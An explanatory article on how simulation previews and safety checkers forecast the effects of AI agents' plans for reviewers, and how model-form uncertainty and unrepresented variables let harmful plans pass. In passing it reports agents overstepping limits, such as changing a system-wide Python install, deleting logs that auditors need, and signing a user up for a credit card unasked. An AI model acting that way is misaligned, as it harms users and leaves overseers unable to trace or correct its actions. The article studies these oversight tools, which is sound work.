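# Model-Form Uncertainty and Unrepresented Variables in Simulation Previews of AI Plans

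## What a simulation preview is and what a reviewer sees

A simulation preview is a simulator's forecast of what a plan would do, which a reviewer reads before anyone carries out the plan. Engineers have long simulated bridges and reactors before building them. Developers now do the same for the plans of AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that book, buy, delete and send things on a person's behalf. Many of these actions are hard to undo, and the reviewer can rarely work out their consequences unaided.

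The forecast in a simulation preview comes from a simplified model of the world. The model's makers may not know whether its equations are right, an uncertainty that modelers call model-form uncertainty. The model may also have no variable for what the plan would damage. Either way, a reviewer can see a forecast that shows no harm and approve a harmful plan.

### An invented example: the town wells

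The town in this example is fictional, and so are its numbers. An AI system, the planner, proposes to pump an extra 40 units of water a day from the town's wells. Before the water manager, who is the reviewer, agrees to this, a simulator works out how far the water level would fall. It starts from an estimate of today's level, applies the extra pumping, and computes the fall from one equation:

fall in water level (meters) = extra pumping (units a day) ÷ k

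The number k is the amount of extra daily pumping that lowers the town's water level by one meter. The town's engineers estimate it at 10, so the simulator forecasts a fall of 40 ÷ 10 = 4 meters. The town allows a fall of up to 6 meters. The manager reads "4 meters, limit 6" and approves the plan.

Hydrologists measure something like k, called a well's specific capacity, by dividing the pumping rate by the drop in water level. Risser (2010), in *Factors Affecting Specific-Capacity Tests and their Application*, reported 24 pumping tests on six low-yielding wells in Pennsylvania. Repeat tests agreed to within about 20 percent when the pumping rate and duration stayed the same, but could differ by much more when these changed. So even a carefully measured k is an estimate specific to the conditions of the test.

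The example is small enough to fix some vocabulary. The water level is a *state variable*, a quantity that the simulator stores and updates as the plan runs. All of a simulator's state variables together make up its *modeled state*, which here is a single number. The *parameter* k is a number that the modelers choose before the run, by measuring it, fitting it to data or guessing. The equation serves as the *transition rule*, which takes the present state and an action and gives the next state. In general form,

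next state = f(present state, action; parameters)

where f is the rule. The well simulator applies its rule once. Most simulators apply theirs over and over, feeding each result back in as the new present state, until the plan ends or the forecast period runs out. The *output* is everything that such a run yields: the value of every state variable at every step, and whatever the program calculates from those values. The *report* is the part of the output that the reviewer reads, usually a few figures or a paragraph.

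The state of one model may be a parameter of another, as the US National Academies point out in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024). For example, k would be a state variable in a more elaborate well simulator that let it change as the rock around the wells dried out.

According to the textbook chapter *Terminology of Simulation Modeling*, modelers should use the smallest set of state variables that describes how the system will develop from the present on. Course notes from Bucknell University add that the set must suffice "relative to the objectives of the study". For a study of queues in a bank, the number of busy tellers and the number of waiting customers may be enough. This is good practice, and the National Academies likewise want a model to be fit for the decision at hand. But modelers choose variables with a particular question in mind, and a planner may later propose something that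 raises a different question.

### A preview in working order

*DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a preview from start to finish. Its agents manage a user's driving day in a simulated city that advances minute by minute, deciding when to leave, which way to go, and where to park or charge. The state variables cover the user, any companion, the car and its energy, the errands done, the money spent, and the city's traffic and facilities. The team fitted some parameters to data, such as the congestion curves, which follow traffic indices from TomTom and Baidu. They set others by hand, including how often incidents occur.

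Before acting, an agent submits up to four candidate plans. The simulator copies the current state into a forecast city, which contains only what the agent could know at that point: typical traffic, service forecasts and incidents it has already seen. It simulates each plan to the end of the day, returns four figures for each (lateness, time spent waiting at a door, money spent and energy margin) and recommends the cheapest plan that gets everything done. The agent reviews these previews itself and can follow or overrule the recommendation.

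With previews, the average score across eight agents rose from 34.6 to 48.2 out of 100, and the number of days that failed only because the car lacked energy for the next day's commute fell from 94 to 17. The test favored the method, though, because the "real" day on which Hu and colleagues scored the agents ran in the same simulator, with that day's surprises filled in. The preview therefore had a variable for everything that could go wrong. The result is good evidence that a preview is worth having when its variables and rules match the world, but it doesn't show how much a preview helps when they don't.

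### Simulators and checkers for AI agents

A forecasting program of this kind is often called a *world model*, particularly when it has learned its rules from data. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that make their predictions in text. Given a web page and a click, for instance, such a model describes the page that would come next. The survey identifies two roles for these models while an agent is at work. As a simulator, the world model generates candidate futures, and the agent chooses the action whose future looks best. As a verifier, it predicts the consequence of an action the agent has already proposed, and a judge approves the action or sends it back.

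The simulator role covers ordinary decisions. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that uses a simulator to predict the page that would appear if it clicked "Purchase", then revises its plan if that page contains an error or an unintended charge. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) presents a model that predicts the next screen of Microsoft Office programs, so an agent can compare several actions without changing the real document.

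Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a checker for agents that operate a computer. For each proposed action, it uses a language model to predict the next change on the screen and the longer-run effect on the task, compares both predictions with written safety policies, and turns any violations into a risk score. If the score is low enough, the action goes ahead. If no candidate action passes, the agent gets an explanation and has to reconsider. Looking ahead is meant to catch actions that seem harmless when the agent takes them. Chen and colleagues watched an agent try to change a computer's system-wide version of Python to get one project running, which would have broken other services that depended on the old version. In another example, an agent cleans up log files, leaving a future auditor with nothing to trace.

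In a second invented case, an office agent plans to free up disk space by deleting 300 old files and emailing the people who created them. A simulated workspace holds copies of the folders and the mailbox. It carries out the deletions on the copies but does not send the emails. The reviewer sees which files would be deleted, how much space that would free and the text of each message. The simulation represents the files, their permissions and the messages as state variables, but it does not represent anyone's reasons for keeping the files.

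The reviewer can also be a person. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that an agent show its user several simulated futures before it commits to anything. In the paper's example, an agent wants to book a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. A traveler asked only to approve the booking might well say yes. The preview lists a 30 percent risk of delay for that option and also shows a later flight that costs $50 more and has no such risk.

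### What drops out on the way to the verdict

The route from the world to an approval has three steps, and each of them throws information away.

The largest loss of detail usually comes at the start, when modelers turn the world into a modeled state. According to the Bucknell University notes, modeling a bank as a queue means ignoring its doors, receptionist and waiting areas. The well simulator reduces a town's groundwater to one number. Business software is harder to simplify safely because its programs are connected in ways that no single screen shows. *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark for agents in such systems, found that current agents fail to model the "invisible, cascading consequences" of their actions.

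A missing value is a different problem from a missing variable. Hu and colleagues tested a fixed plan that was optimal on the forecast. It completed all 144 test days according to the forecast, but only 113 in the simulated city, and most of the failures were missed appointments. The simulator has variables for crashes, queues and messages from the user. The forecast lacked only their values for that day, which an agent with better information could have filled in. The bank model has no variable for a receptionist, and more information about the day would not add one.

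The report also omits some of what the simulator models. The driving simulator tracks time spent walking and includes it in the total cost used to rank the plans, but walking time is not one of the four figures that the agent gets back for each plan. Some users travel with a companion who cannot walk far, and a reviewer who cared about the companion would have to ask about walking. According to He and Lim, three choices shape any report of this sort: how far ahead the simulation runs, how many alternatives it displays and how much detail it includes. A preview that stops on Friday leaves out what breaks on Monday, even if the simulator could have computed it. These omissions are the easiest to repair because the designers can lengthen the run or print more of the output, but they cannot print variables that the simulator never stored.

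Finally, the reviewer turns the report into a verdict, often a plain yes or no. Forecast falls of 4 meters and 5.9 meters both pass a 6-meter limit, and the two approvals look the same. The verdict also may not depend on the report in the way one would hope. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, let agents consult predictions before acting in simulated digital workflows. Agents that did so changed their action about nine times in ten. Depending on the model, the change improved safety in anywhere from none to a fifth of the cases the team counted. When the team deliberately corrupted the content of the predictions, safety gains could still persist. This suggests the agents sometimes reacted to the presence of a warning and paid little attention to its content.

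In those workflows, all four models that Zhao and colleagues compared followed the safety rules more often with a hard gate, which blocks an action when its predicted outcome is bad, than with optional advice. On household tasks, the same gate lowered the rate of confirmed safe success for three of the four. Part of the drop is explained by unreliable predictions, especially about events several steps ahead.

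Bad forecasts cannot fully explain why agents struggle to benefit from simulators. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled out bad forecasts in their interactive tasks by letting agents experiment in an exact clone of the environment. Most of the models still did worse on average with the clone than without it. These models are older than those of Zhao and colleagues, and the driving agents show that newer ones can benefit from a good simulator. Even among the driving agents, results depended on how each agent used the simulator's output. One kept ignoring cheaper plans the simulator had found, while the strongest did worse when forced to follow the recommendation. He and Lim expect human reviewers to find comparing several futures taxing, but their paper is a design proposal without a user study.

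### Three questions for the reviewer

A reviewer who reads the report carefully still has to decide whether to believe it. In the wells example, the manager can ask whether the numbers are right, such as whether k is really 10, and whether the equations are right, since the water level may not fall in strict proportion to the pumping. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has to judge risk calculations for nuclear plants, calls the first kind of doubt parameter uncertainty and the second model uncertainty. It adds a third, completeness uncertainty, for whatever the analysis leaves out.

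The manager also needs to ask whether the simulator represents the thing that could be harmed at all, and nothing in the preview prompts that question. The well simulator stores the water level but nothing about what is dissolved in the water.

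## Parameter uncertainty and model-form uncertainty

The general rule is next state = f(present state, action; parameters). Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of the parameters, taking f as given, while model-form uncertainty is doubt about f itself.

Exploring parameter uncertainty is fairly mechanical. The modeler keeps f fixed, runs the simulator with many plausible parameter values, and gets a range of forecasts. The real outcome falls within that range if f is right and the right values are among those tried, but if f is wrong, the outcome may fall outside the range whatever values the modeler tries.

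### The wells and an unmapped fault

The town's engineers put k at 10, but suppose their tests are consistent with any value from 8 to 12. Pumping an extra 40 units a day would then lower the water by between 40 ÷ 12 = 3.3 meters and 40 ÷ 8 = 5 meters. The limit is 6 meters, so the plan passes for every value in that range, and the manager's approval doesn't depend on the exact value of k. The plan would fail only if k were below about 6.7.

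Now suppose that an unmapped, sealed fault in the rock runs near the wells and blocks water that would otherwise flow in from one side. The engineers' tests were too short for the effect of pumping to reach the fault, so it did not affect their estimate of k. Under steady pumping, the fault doubles the fall in water level.

| Fall in water level (meters) | k = 8 | k = 10 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
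| Simulator's equation | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Reality, with the fault | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The two rows don't overlap. Every value in the bottom row breaks the limit, but the preview would not have shown a breach for any k between 8 and 12. Measuring k more precisely wouldn't have helped. If the engineers had established that k was exactly 10, the preview would have forecast a fall of exactly 4 meters, and the water would still have fallen by 8.

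The range on a preview often covers only uncertainty about the parameters, so a reviewer should ask what it includes. In his 2016 lecture slides, *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, the statistician Tony O'Hagan complained that applied mathematics had good tools for carrying uncertainty about inputs through a model but did not account for errors in the model's structure.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is partly up to the modeler. Suppose the town goes ahead and the water falls by 8 meters. One engineer concludes that k was really 5, while another keeps k at 10 and adds a fault to the equation. Both models now match the observation perfectly. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, accept that the same mismatch can come from bad parameters or a bad model form, and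 that which one to blame is a modeling choice. (A digital twin is a simulator that is continually updated with measurements from the real object it represents.) But the choice affects forecasts for the next plan. If the town later wants to pump hard for a single afternoon, too briefly for the fault to matter, the engineer who settled on k = 5 will forecast twice the real fall.

The same review adds a category called approximation uncertainty for simulators that learn their rules from data. A neural network has no short list of physically meaningful numbers like k to re-measure, and it may have learned its rules poorly for situations that were rare in its training data.

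### An equation with a term for the model's error

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the standard way to write model error down in *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001). Calibration is the adjustment of a simulator's parameters until its output fits measurements. The usual practice had been to find the best-fitting values and then use the simulator as if those values were known and its equations were true. Kennedy and O'Hagan instead wrote each measurement as a sum:

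observation = ρ × simulator output(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

The symbol x stands for the conditions that people can set or measure, such as the amount of pumping, and θ (theta) stands for the unknown parameters, such as k. The model discrepancy, δ (delta), is the gap that remains between reality and the simulator when its parameters are set as well as possible. It depends on x, because a model may be nearly right under some conditions and badly wrong under others. Measurement noise, ε (epsilon), differs from one reading to the next and averages out over many. The factor ρ (rho) rescales the simulator's output. Later writers mostly drop it, and *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) explains that this changes little because ρ can be treated as another unknown parameter.

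In the wells example, with k = 10 and a pumping rate of 40, the simulator output is 4 meters and the real fall is 8 meters, so δ is 4 meters.

The modeler can't look up the discrepancy function δ and has to estimate it along with θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan did this with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. Before seeing any data, the modeler treats many smooth curves centered on zero as possible. Each measurement makes curves that pass far from it less likely. Adding the estimated δ to the simulator's output gives a corrected forecast.

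Kennedy and O'Hagan themselves noticed an oddity in the definition. In a passage quoted in UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, they ask what the "true" parameter values of an imperfect model could be, given that even those values would not produce perfect predictions. One answer is the values that fit best. The documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator uses this answer in its *Definition of Term*, which defines discrepancy as reality minus the simulator's output at the "best input". Another answer applies when the parameter has a physical meaning. The parameter then has a true value whether or not that value gives the best fit, so the two answers can differ.

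### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, showed how far apart they can come with an example simple enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work y. The simulator is a straight line,

y = βx

where β (beta) is the rate at which the machine converts effort into work. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction, and loses proportionally more as the effort rises:

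y = 0.65x ÷ (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 2, the simulator with the true β predicts 1.30 units of work and the machine does 1.18. At an effort of 6, it predicts 3.90 and the machine does 3.00.

An analyst who knows nothing about the friction collects noisy measurements and fits the straight line to them. O'Hagan tabulated the resulting estimates of β, with the uncertainty that the analysis itself reports in parentheses:

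| Number of measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The true value is 0.65. With 91 measurements at efforts up to 4, the analyst reports 0.571 ± 0.012, an error of more than six times the stated uncertainty. In the last column, the error is about seventeen times the stated uncertainty. The entry 0.656 is close to the true value only by luck, since the estimate moves away again as more data come in.

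More data don't help because they only average out the noise. The analyst is fitting a straight line to a curve, and with unlimited measurements the fit converges to the straight line closest to that curve over the range measured. The closest line depends on the range, so the estimate in each column converges to a different wrong number. The reported uncertainty still shrinks to zero because the calculation assumes that the true relationship is a straight line.

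A second example in O'Hagan's slides shows what this does to a forecast. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The object's true temperature peaks at 12.2 after 2.2 units of time. The simulator has a slightly wrong cooling curve. When calibrated on 91 measurements from the first unit of time, it predicts a peak of 19.4, give or take 1.6, after 5 units of time. When calibrated on measurements up to time 4, which include the peak, it predicts 11.9, which is much closer. A reviewer enforcing a temperature limit would want to know which calibration the preview used.

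Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy term to the simple machine, using a Gaussian process centered on zero. The estimate of β became much less certain, as it should, and more data no longer increased confidence in a wrong value, but the estimate still missed the true β. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, well inside the measured range, were correct and improved with more measurements. At an effort of 6, when all the measurements lay below 4, extra data did not improve the prediction. The interval there was wide and happened to be adequate, but predictions get worse further out. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to zero, so the corrected forecast becomes the same as the calibrated simulator's.

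### Why data alone cannot separate the two

The estimate of β fails for a reason that one line of algebra can show. Pick any value of β and define

δ(x) = reality(x) − βx

The simulator plus this δ reproduces reality exactly. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work. The simulator gives 2.60 with β = 0.65, which a δ of −0.43 corrects, and 2.00 with β = 0.50, which a δ of +0.17 corrects equally well. The same is true at every other effort. With unlimited measurements, the analyst would learn the real curve perfectly within the measured range but still not know how much of it to attribute to β and how much to δ. Statisticians say that β and δ are not identifiable.

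The analyst's prior assumptions have to break the tie, because the data cannot. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), assumptions about the discrepancy can keep influencing the parameter estimate however much data the analyst collects. This is unusual in statistics, where enough data normally outweigh the starting assumptions.

Good assumptions are easy to find for the simple machine, because anyone who knows about friction would expect no loss at zero effort and growing losses after that. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan built this in by requiring δ to be zero and flat at an effort of 0, and to slope downward at 0.5 and 1.5. They recovered the true β only with realistic assumptions of this kind. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the difficulty is typical of physical models in general, where it is harder to guess what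 the model is missing.

Statisticians have since looked for ways around this. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, review several. A popular one defines the right θ as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality on average over the conditions of interest. This makes the answer unique, but for the simple machine it would be the bottom row of the table (0.605, 0.565 or 0.529, depending on the range), never 0.65. Li and Xiong point out that a well-defined target doesn't guarantee the physically correct value or reliable forecasts outside the measured range.

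Li and Xiong's method splits the discrepancy into a part that would remain even at the true parameter values and a part that comes from using the wrong ones. To make the split unique, the modeler must specify in advance the average of the first part over chosen conditions. Without better information, the default is zero. For the simple machine, that default would be nearly right at very low efforts but wrong at efforts between 2 and 4. When Li and Xiong applied the method to the mirrors used in chip-making machines, it predicted their behavior accurately, and much better than existing methods did, at temperatures far above those in the calibration data. So extrapolation can work, but it depends on an assumption about the model's error that cannot be checked against the calibration data.

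This matters a lot for previews, because a plan usually proposes something that hasn't been done before. If the town has never pumped an extra 40 units a day for months, a forecast of the effects is an extrapolation. Past data may have corrected the simulator well for the town's current pumping but have little bearing on the plan.

### Experiments on the simulator

If the answer depends on prior judgments about a model's error, modelers need a disciplined way to form them. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025) offer one in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*. They divide discrepancy into an internal part, which modelers can assess by experimenting on the simulator, and an external part, which they cannot assess this way.

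To measure internal discrepancy, the modeler deliberately relaxes the simulator's simplifications and watches how much the output moves. Goldstein and colleagues give six kinds of perturbation:

- vary parameters that modelers normally hold fixed;
- give different groups, such as age groups, their own parameter values when the simulator uses the same ones for all, or divide people more finely;
- let constant parameters change over time or from place to place;
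- add a little random noise to the state variables at every step;
- solve the equations more accurately, for example on a finer grid;
- vary the starting conditions, the conditions at the model's edges or the outside influences on it.

The modeler fixes the inputs and runs the simulator many times with random perturbations. The average shift in the output estimates the bias that the simplifications cause, and the spread estimates how uncertain they make the forecast. The modeler repeats this for other input settings, since both estimates may differ. The method needs no real-world data, but it does need access to the simulator's code. For instance, the modeler can add noise to the state variables only if the program exposes them.

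Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a classic model of predators and prey, in which the two populations rise and fall in turn. Their "real" system was a more complicated, partly random version of the model, with slightly different starting populations and rates that drifted over time. They began with a cautious guess that the simple model might be off by 15 percent, which left 60 of 750 parameter settings compatible with the data. For each of these 60, they ran 200 versions with perturbed starting populations and drifting rates. At a typical setting, uncertainty about the starting populations dominated early on, and the drifting rates sometimes dominated later. The total discrepancy was well below 15 percent.

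The runs also showed how the model's errors at different times are correlated, which a single percentage for model error would not capture. If the model misses the first population peak in a certain way, it will probably miss the second in a related way. Goldstein and colleagues used the observed first peak to adjust the forecast of the second, which moved closer to the true value and became more precise.

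The demonstration is an easier test of the method than most real problems would be. The made-up reality differed from the simulator mainly in its starting populations and drifting rates, which were the two things the team chose to perturb, although the drift had a different shape in the two cases. For everything else, the team added an external discrepancy of 2 percent, a figure based on judgment rather than experiment.

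External discrepancy covers processes that the modelers know they left out, gaps in their understanding, and experiments they lacked the time or skill to run. What counts as external therefore depends partly on how much effort they put in. In the wells example, engineers could let k drift by 10 percent over the seasons, or start from a different water level, and the forecast of 4 meters would spread out a little. To reach the 8 meters that the fault causes, they would have to try halving k. Since nothing in the simulator gives them a reason to try such a large change, they would only think of it if they already suspected something like a fault.

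Goldstein and colleagues handle external discrepancy with a "reified" model (to reify is to treat something abstract as real). This is an imaginary simulator, f*, that includes all the refinements the modelers can think of, from better science to more accurate solutions. They assume that reality equals the output of f* plus an error with no remaining pattern. Under this assumption, the actual simulator, f, is informative about the world only because it is informative about f*.

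Nobody can run f*, but modelers can describe how it would probably differ from f. Suppose f is roughly a straight line, a + bx, plus small wiggles. A simple description of f* is another line, a* + b*x, with its own wiggles, where a* and b* are uncertain but centered on a and b. The uncertain slope allows for an error that grows with x. Simpler approaches add the same error term everywhere, which lets the line shift up or down but doesn't change its slope. For the wells, an uncertain slope means that each extra unit of pumping may lower the water by more than 1/k meters, so forecasts are less certain for larger plans.

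Modelers with a specific omission in mind can also estimate its effect. Goldstein and colleagues describe earlier work on a possible shutdown of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, in which researchers used a model that divided the ocean into compartments. They added a notional compartment to represent circulation that the model lacked, and worked out how it would affect the others.

Goldstein and colleagues say that confounding between parameters and discrepancy is "not an issue" in their approach, because the modelers assess each source of uncertainty separately. They are right, and their claim is consistent with O'Hagan's. He argues that separating the two requires prior knowledge, and their procedure is one way to supply it. Knowledge about internal discrepancy comes from experiments that another team could repeat, while knowledge about external discrepancy comes from the modelers' judgment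 about what they have missed. The reified model expresses that judgment mathematically but doesn't make it better informed.

### A bridge in June and in winter

*Embedding model-form uncertainty in probabilistic calibration of digital twins for bridges* (Andrés Arcones, Weiser and colleagues, 2026) tests these methods on a real road bridge, the Nibelungenbrücke in Worms, Germany, which is fitted with sensors. Sunlight and air temperature make the bridge bend, and engineers need to allow for that bending when they look for signs of damage. The researchers built a deliberately simple model of how heat moves through the bridge.

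The model computes the temperature across a two-dimensional slice of the bridge every half hour from the air temperature, wind and sunlight. It leaves out the asphalt on the deck, shade, the changing angle of the sun and the heat from traffic. Four sensors in the concrete, at the top, bottom, north and south of the slice, measure the actual temperature for comparison. The team had more than two years of data but calibrated the model only on data from June 2024, so that they could test it in other seasons.

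The team calibrated the model in three steps. First, they estimated where the sensors sit in the simplified geometry and how readily heat spreads through the concrete. The estimate for heat spread fell to the lowest value allowed. The team took this as a clear sign that the model's form was wrong and a reason not to trust that number elsewhere. Second, they estimated three correction factors for heat exchange at the surface, one each for air passing over the deck, air passing over the other outside faces, and sunlight. Third, they estimated how much unexplained error remained at each sensor.

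The second step contains the main idea. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation the discrepancy is added after the simulator has finished. It corrects the temperature at a sensor but has no way into the heat equations, so the modeler can't carry it over to other places or to quantities that nobody measures. Andrés Arcones and colleagues put the discrepancy inside the parameters instead:

observation = simulator output(θ + δ) + ε

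They gave the two air-exchange factors a distribution instead of fixed values. They then ran the simulator with many draws from that distribution, and its equations carried the variation through to every temperature in the slice. This gave them an uncertainty for the bending of the cross-section, which no sensor measures directly and which they computed from the whole temperature field.

The drawback is that the factors no longer mean what their names suggest. The factor for the outside faces averaged 21, where 1 means no correction. The team calls such values implausible for a physical coefficient and describes the factor as a carrier of model discrepancy. The factor for the deck is easier to interpret. Its typical value of 0.45 roughly halves the heat exchange, as an asphalt layer missing from the model might.

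The test covered July 2023 to August 2025. For each sensor, the model gave an interval meant to contain 90 percent of the readings. The table compares the embedded method with a version that had no correction factors and treated all the mismatch as noise.

| Readings inside the 90 percent interval | Deck top, mismatch as noise | Deck top, embedded | Other three sensors, mismatch as noise | Other three sensors, embedded |
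|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (calibration) | 91% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Whole test period | 78% | 37% | 60% | 82% |
| Winters | 72% | 2% | 39% | 72% |
| Summers | 85% | 76% | 79% | 93% |

The June results all look fine. In the other seasons, embedding the discrepancy clearly helped at the three sensors away from the deck. It failed at the deck top, where almost every winter reading fell outside the interval. The alternative version covered more readings there partly because its intervals were much wider, but the embedded method also did worse on a score that penalizes needless width.

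Andrés Arcones and colleagues traced the failure to a correction that suited only June. The uncorrected model ran about 0.7°C too cold at the deck top that month, and the calibration removed the error by making the deck warmer. The same correction applied all year, but outside June the uncorrected model already tended to run too warm. The correction added to that error, and the corrected model overestimated the deck's temperature by 2°C in winter. Because the June error was nearly constant, a constant correction absorbed most of it and the calibration left only a narrow spread. At the other sensors the error had varied within June, which produced a wide spread that was still useful in January. As with the simple machine, the deck-top model fit well over a limited range and had a small stated uncertainty, but was wrong outside that range.

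The large number of readings offered little protection, because the model's error was nearly the same from one half hour to the next. Each sensor supplied 1,409 readings for the calibration, but the team estimated that these were equivalent to only 9 to 77 independent readings.

Andrés Arcones and colleagues say that the uncertainty they compute reflects the type of model they chose and is not "a comprehensive bound on all modelling errors". A calibration can only represent discrepancy present in its data, and their data came from one month. They suggest that the winter errors may come from frost, ice, snow and evaporation, which the model does not include, and recommend calibrating on several seasons.

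### What a discrepancy term can correct

If ice did cause some of the winter errors, the bridge model was wrong because it had no variable for ice, but the sensors still picked up the effect. Ice changes the temperature of the concrete, which the model calculates and four sensors measure. With a few winters of data, the team could correct for ice without representing it in the model. But if road salt corroded the steel without changing the temperatures, the heat model could match every reading for years while the bridge got weaker.

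A discrepancy term corrects the simulator's outputs. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation it has the same units as the output, meters for the wells and degrees for the bridge. Embedding the term in the parameters lets it also correct other quantities, but only those the modeler can calculate from the simulator's state variables, such as the bending of the bridge. Data can inform the term only where somebody measures the quantity itself or something related to it.

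For the wells, a δ of 4 meters would correct the forecast from 4 meters to 8, and the manager would reject the plan. But suppose the extra pumping also draws salty water toward the wells. The simulator has no output for salt, so δ has nothing to correct, and measurements of the water level would not reveal the salt unless the two happened to be linked. The preview would omit the salt even if the engineers got the water level exactly right.

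## Variables the simulator does not represent

A simulator does not represent a variable, such as the salt near the town's wells, if two real situations that differ in that variable can have the same description in the simulator. Each description must be as accurate as the simulator's state variables and parameters allow.

Two towns can have the same water level and the same k even though one has fresh water all the way down and the other has salty water a short distance below its wells. The well simulator holds the same two numbers for both towns, so salt is an unrepresented variable. Similarly, the office simulation doesn't represent whether anyone needs a file. Two folders may hold identical files with identical permissions when a lawyer needs one set for a trial next spring and nobody needs the other.

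In symbols, write s for a real situation and φ(s) for its description in the simulator. A variable V is unrepresented if there are two possible situations, s₁ and s₂, for which

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) but V(s₁) ≠ V(s₂)

So no formula can compute V from what the simulator stores. The test assumes the descriptions are accurate so that it can distinguish missing variables from missing values, such as the day's crashes, which the driving forecast lacked.

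Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, say a learned model has state sufficiency if any two moments with the same model state also have the same real state. Such a model has no unrepresented variables. They could require this because they studied toy systems, such as a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart, whose whole state fits in three to six numbers. No simulator of a town could meet this condition, but a reviewer only needs the simulator to represent whatever the plan might harm.

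The test is harder to apply to learned simulators because their state is a long list of unlabeled numbers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a small second network, called a probe, to recover known quantities from the model's state. A single image of the cart shows the pole's position but not its speed, since two poles at the same angle can be swinging in opposite directions. When two of the models received one image at a time, the probe recovered speed no better than a control trained on shuffled answers. With three successive images, its error fell to about a tenth of the control's. A failed probe suggests that a variable is missing. If the probe succeeds, the state usually carries the variable, but some different situations may still share a state.

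### Five cases and their remedies

A preview can miss a harm for several reasons, and each needs a different repair. The examples in this table extend the wells story. In the last two, the simulator is larger and also computes the flow of a nearby stream.

| Case | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An omitted cause changes a modeled output | An unmapped fault doubles the fall in water level | Correct the equation or add a discrepancy term |
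| The harm falls on something omitted | Salt enters the drinking water | Add a variable and a rule for it, or investigate it outside the simulator |
| An omitted variable is both a cause and the place where harm falls | Pumping compacts a layer of clay, which then yields less water, and the ground above sinks and cracks houses | Add the variable; correcting the water level is not enough |
| The simulator holds the variable but the report leaves it out | The simulator computes that the stream will dry up, and the report gives only the water level | Put it in the report |
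| The report includes the variable but nobody counts the change as harm | The manager reads that the stream will dry up and has no rule about streams | Ask who depends on the stream, and set a limit |

The fault is a model-form error of the kind already discussed. It also passes the test for an unrepresented variable, even if the engineers lower k to 5 to allow for it, because a town with tighter rock and no fault could have the same k. But the fault's harm appears in the water level, which the simulator forecasts, so anyone who measures the level after pumping starts will see that the forecast was wrong. Salt can do harm without causing such a mismatch.

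The clay is the easiest case to mishandle. Suppose the engineers notice that the water falls faster than forecast and fit a discrepancy term that makes later forecasts accurate. The houses will still crack, and the engineers will have removed the only sign in their data that the simulator was missing something. They should look for the reason for a mismatch before correcting it.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) describes an agent that, when asked to book a flight, also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. A simulated booking site could hold the new card account in its state while the report listed only the flight and the price. The paper argues that agents must tell users about side effects that may matter to them, especially surprising ones, and sometimes before acting.

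If the preview shows the change and nobody objects, a better simulator won't help. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent deletes log files. A checker whose written policies never mention audits would approve the deletion even if the preview listed every deleted file. Whether anyone objects also depends on who reviews the preview. The water manager is responsible for the wells, and a farmer downstream would read the figure for the stream quite differently.

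### Inference, averages and late harm

A reviewer can sometimes infer a harm that the simulator doesn't represent. For example, a manager who sees a forecast 4-meter fall in groundwater may use a map and some knowledge of hydrology to infer that seawater could enter a coastal town's supply. The simulator still doesn't represent salt, since it could have produced the same forecast for an inland town.

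*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a method in which a person estimates damage that a robot's model leaves out. In the paper's example, a robot has to push a box to a goal quickly, and its model omits the fact that pushing the box over a rug makes the rug dirty. The robot plans its best route and gives some sample routes to a person, who shares its map of the room and estimates the damage. If the damage is above a tolerance, the person picks the change to the room that prevents the most damage for the effort involved, such as moving the rug, and the robot plans again. They repeat this until the damage is tolerable or no remaining change is worth making. The robot never has to represent dirt on rugs. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein intend the method only for damage that is not safety-critical.

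The person can spot the rug problem because the robot shares whole routes. A report containing only "box delivered in 14 seconds" would have hidden it. So a preview should let reviewers see the simulated plan in detail as well as a summary, since they may know things about the world that the simulator's makers left out. This safeguard is weak, though, because it depends on a reviewer having the right knowledge and thinking to use it.

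An average can also hide local differences. The well simulator stores one water level for the whole town. Suppose it forecasts a fall of 4 meters, which is exactly right on average, but the water falls by 7 meters in the northern half and 1 meter in the southern half. The fall in the north exceeds the 6-meter limit. In another town with the same modeled state, the water might fall by 4 meters everywhere. The simulator therefore represents the average level but not the level in the north, and the reviewer has to apply the test to the quantity that the harm depends on.

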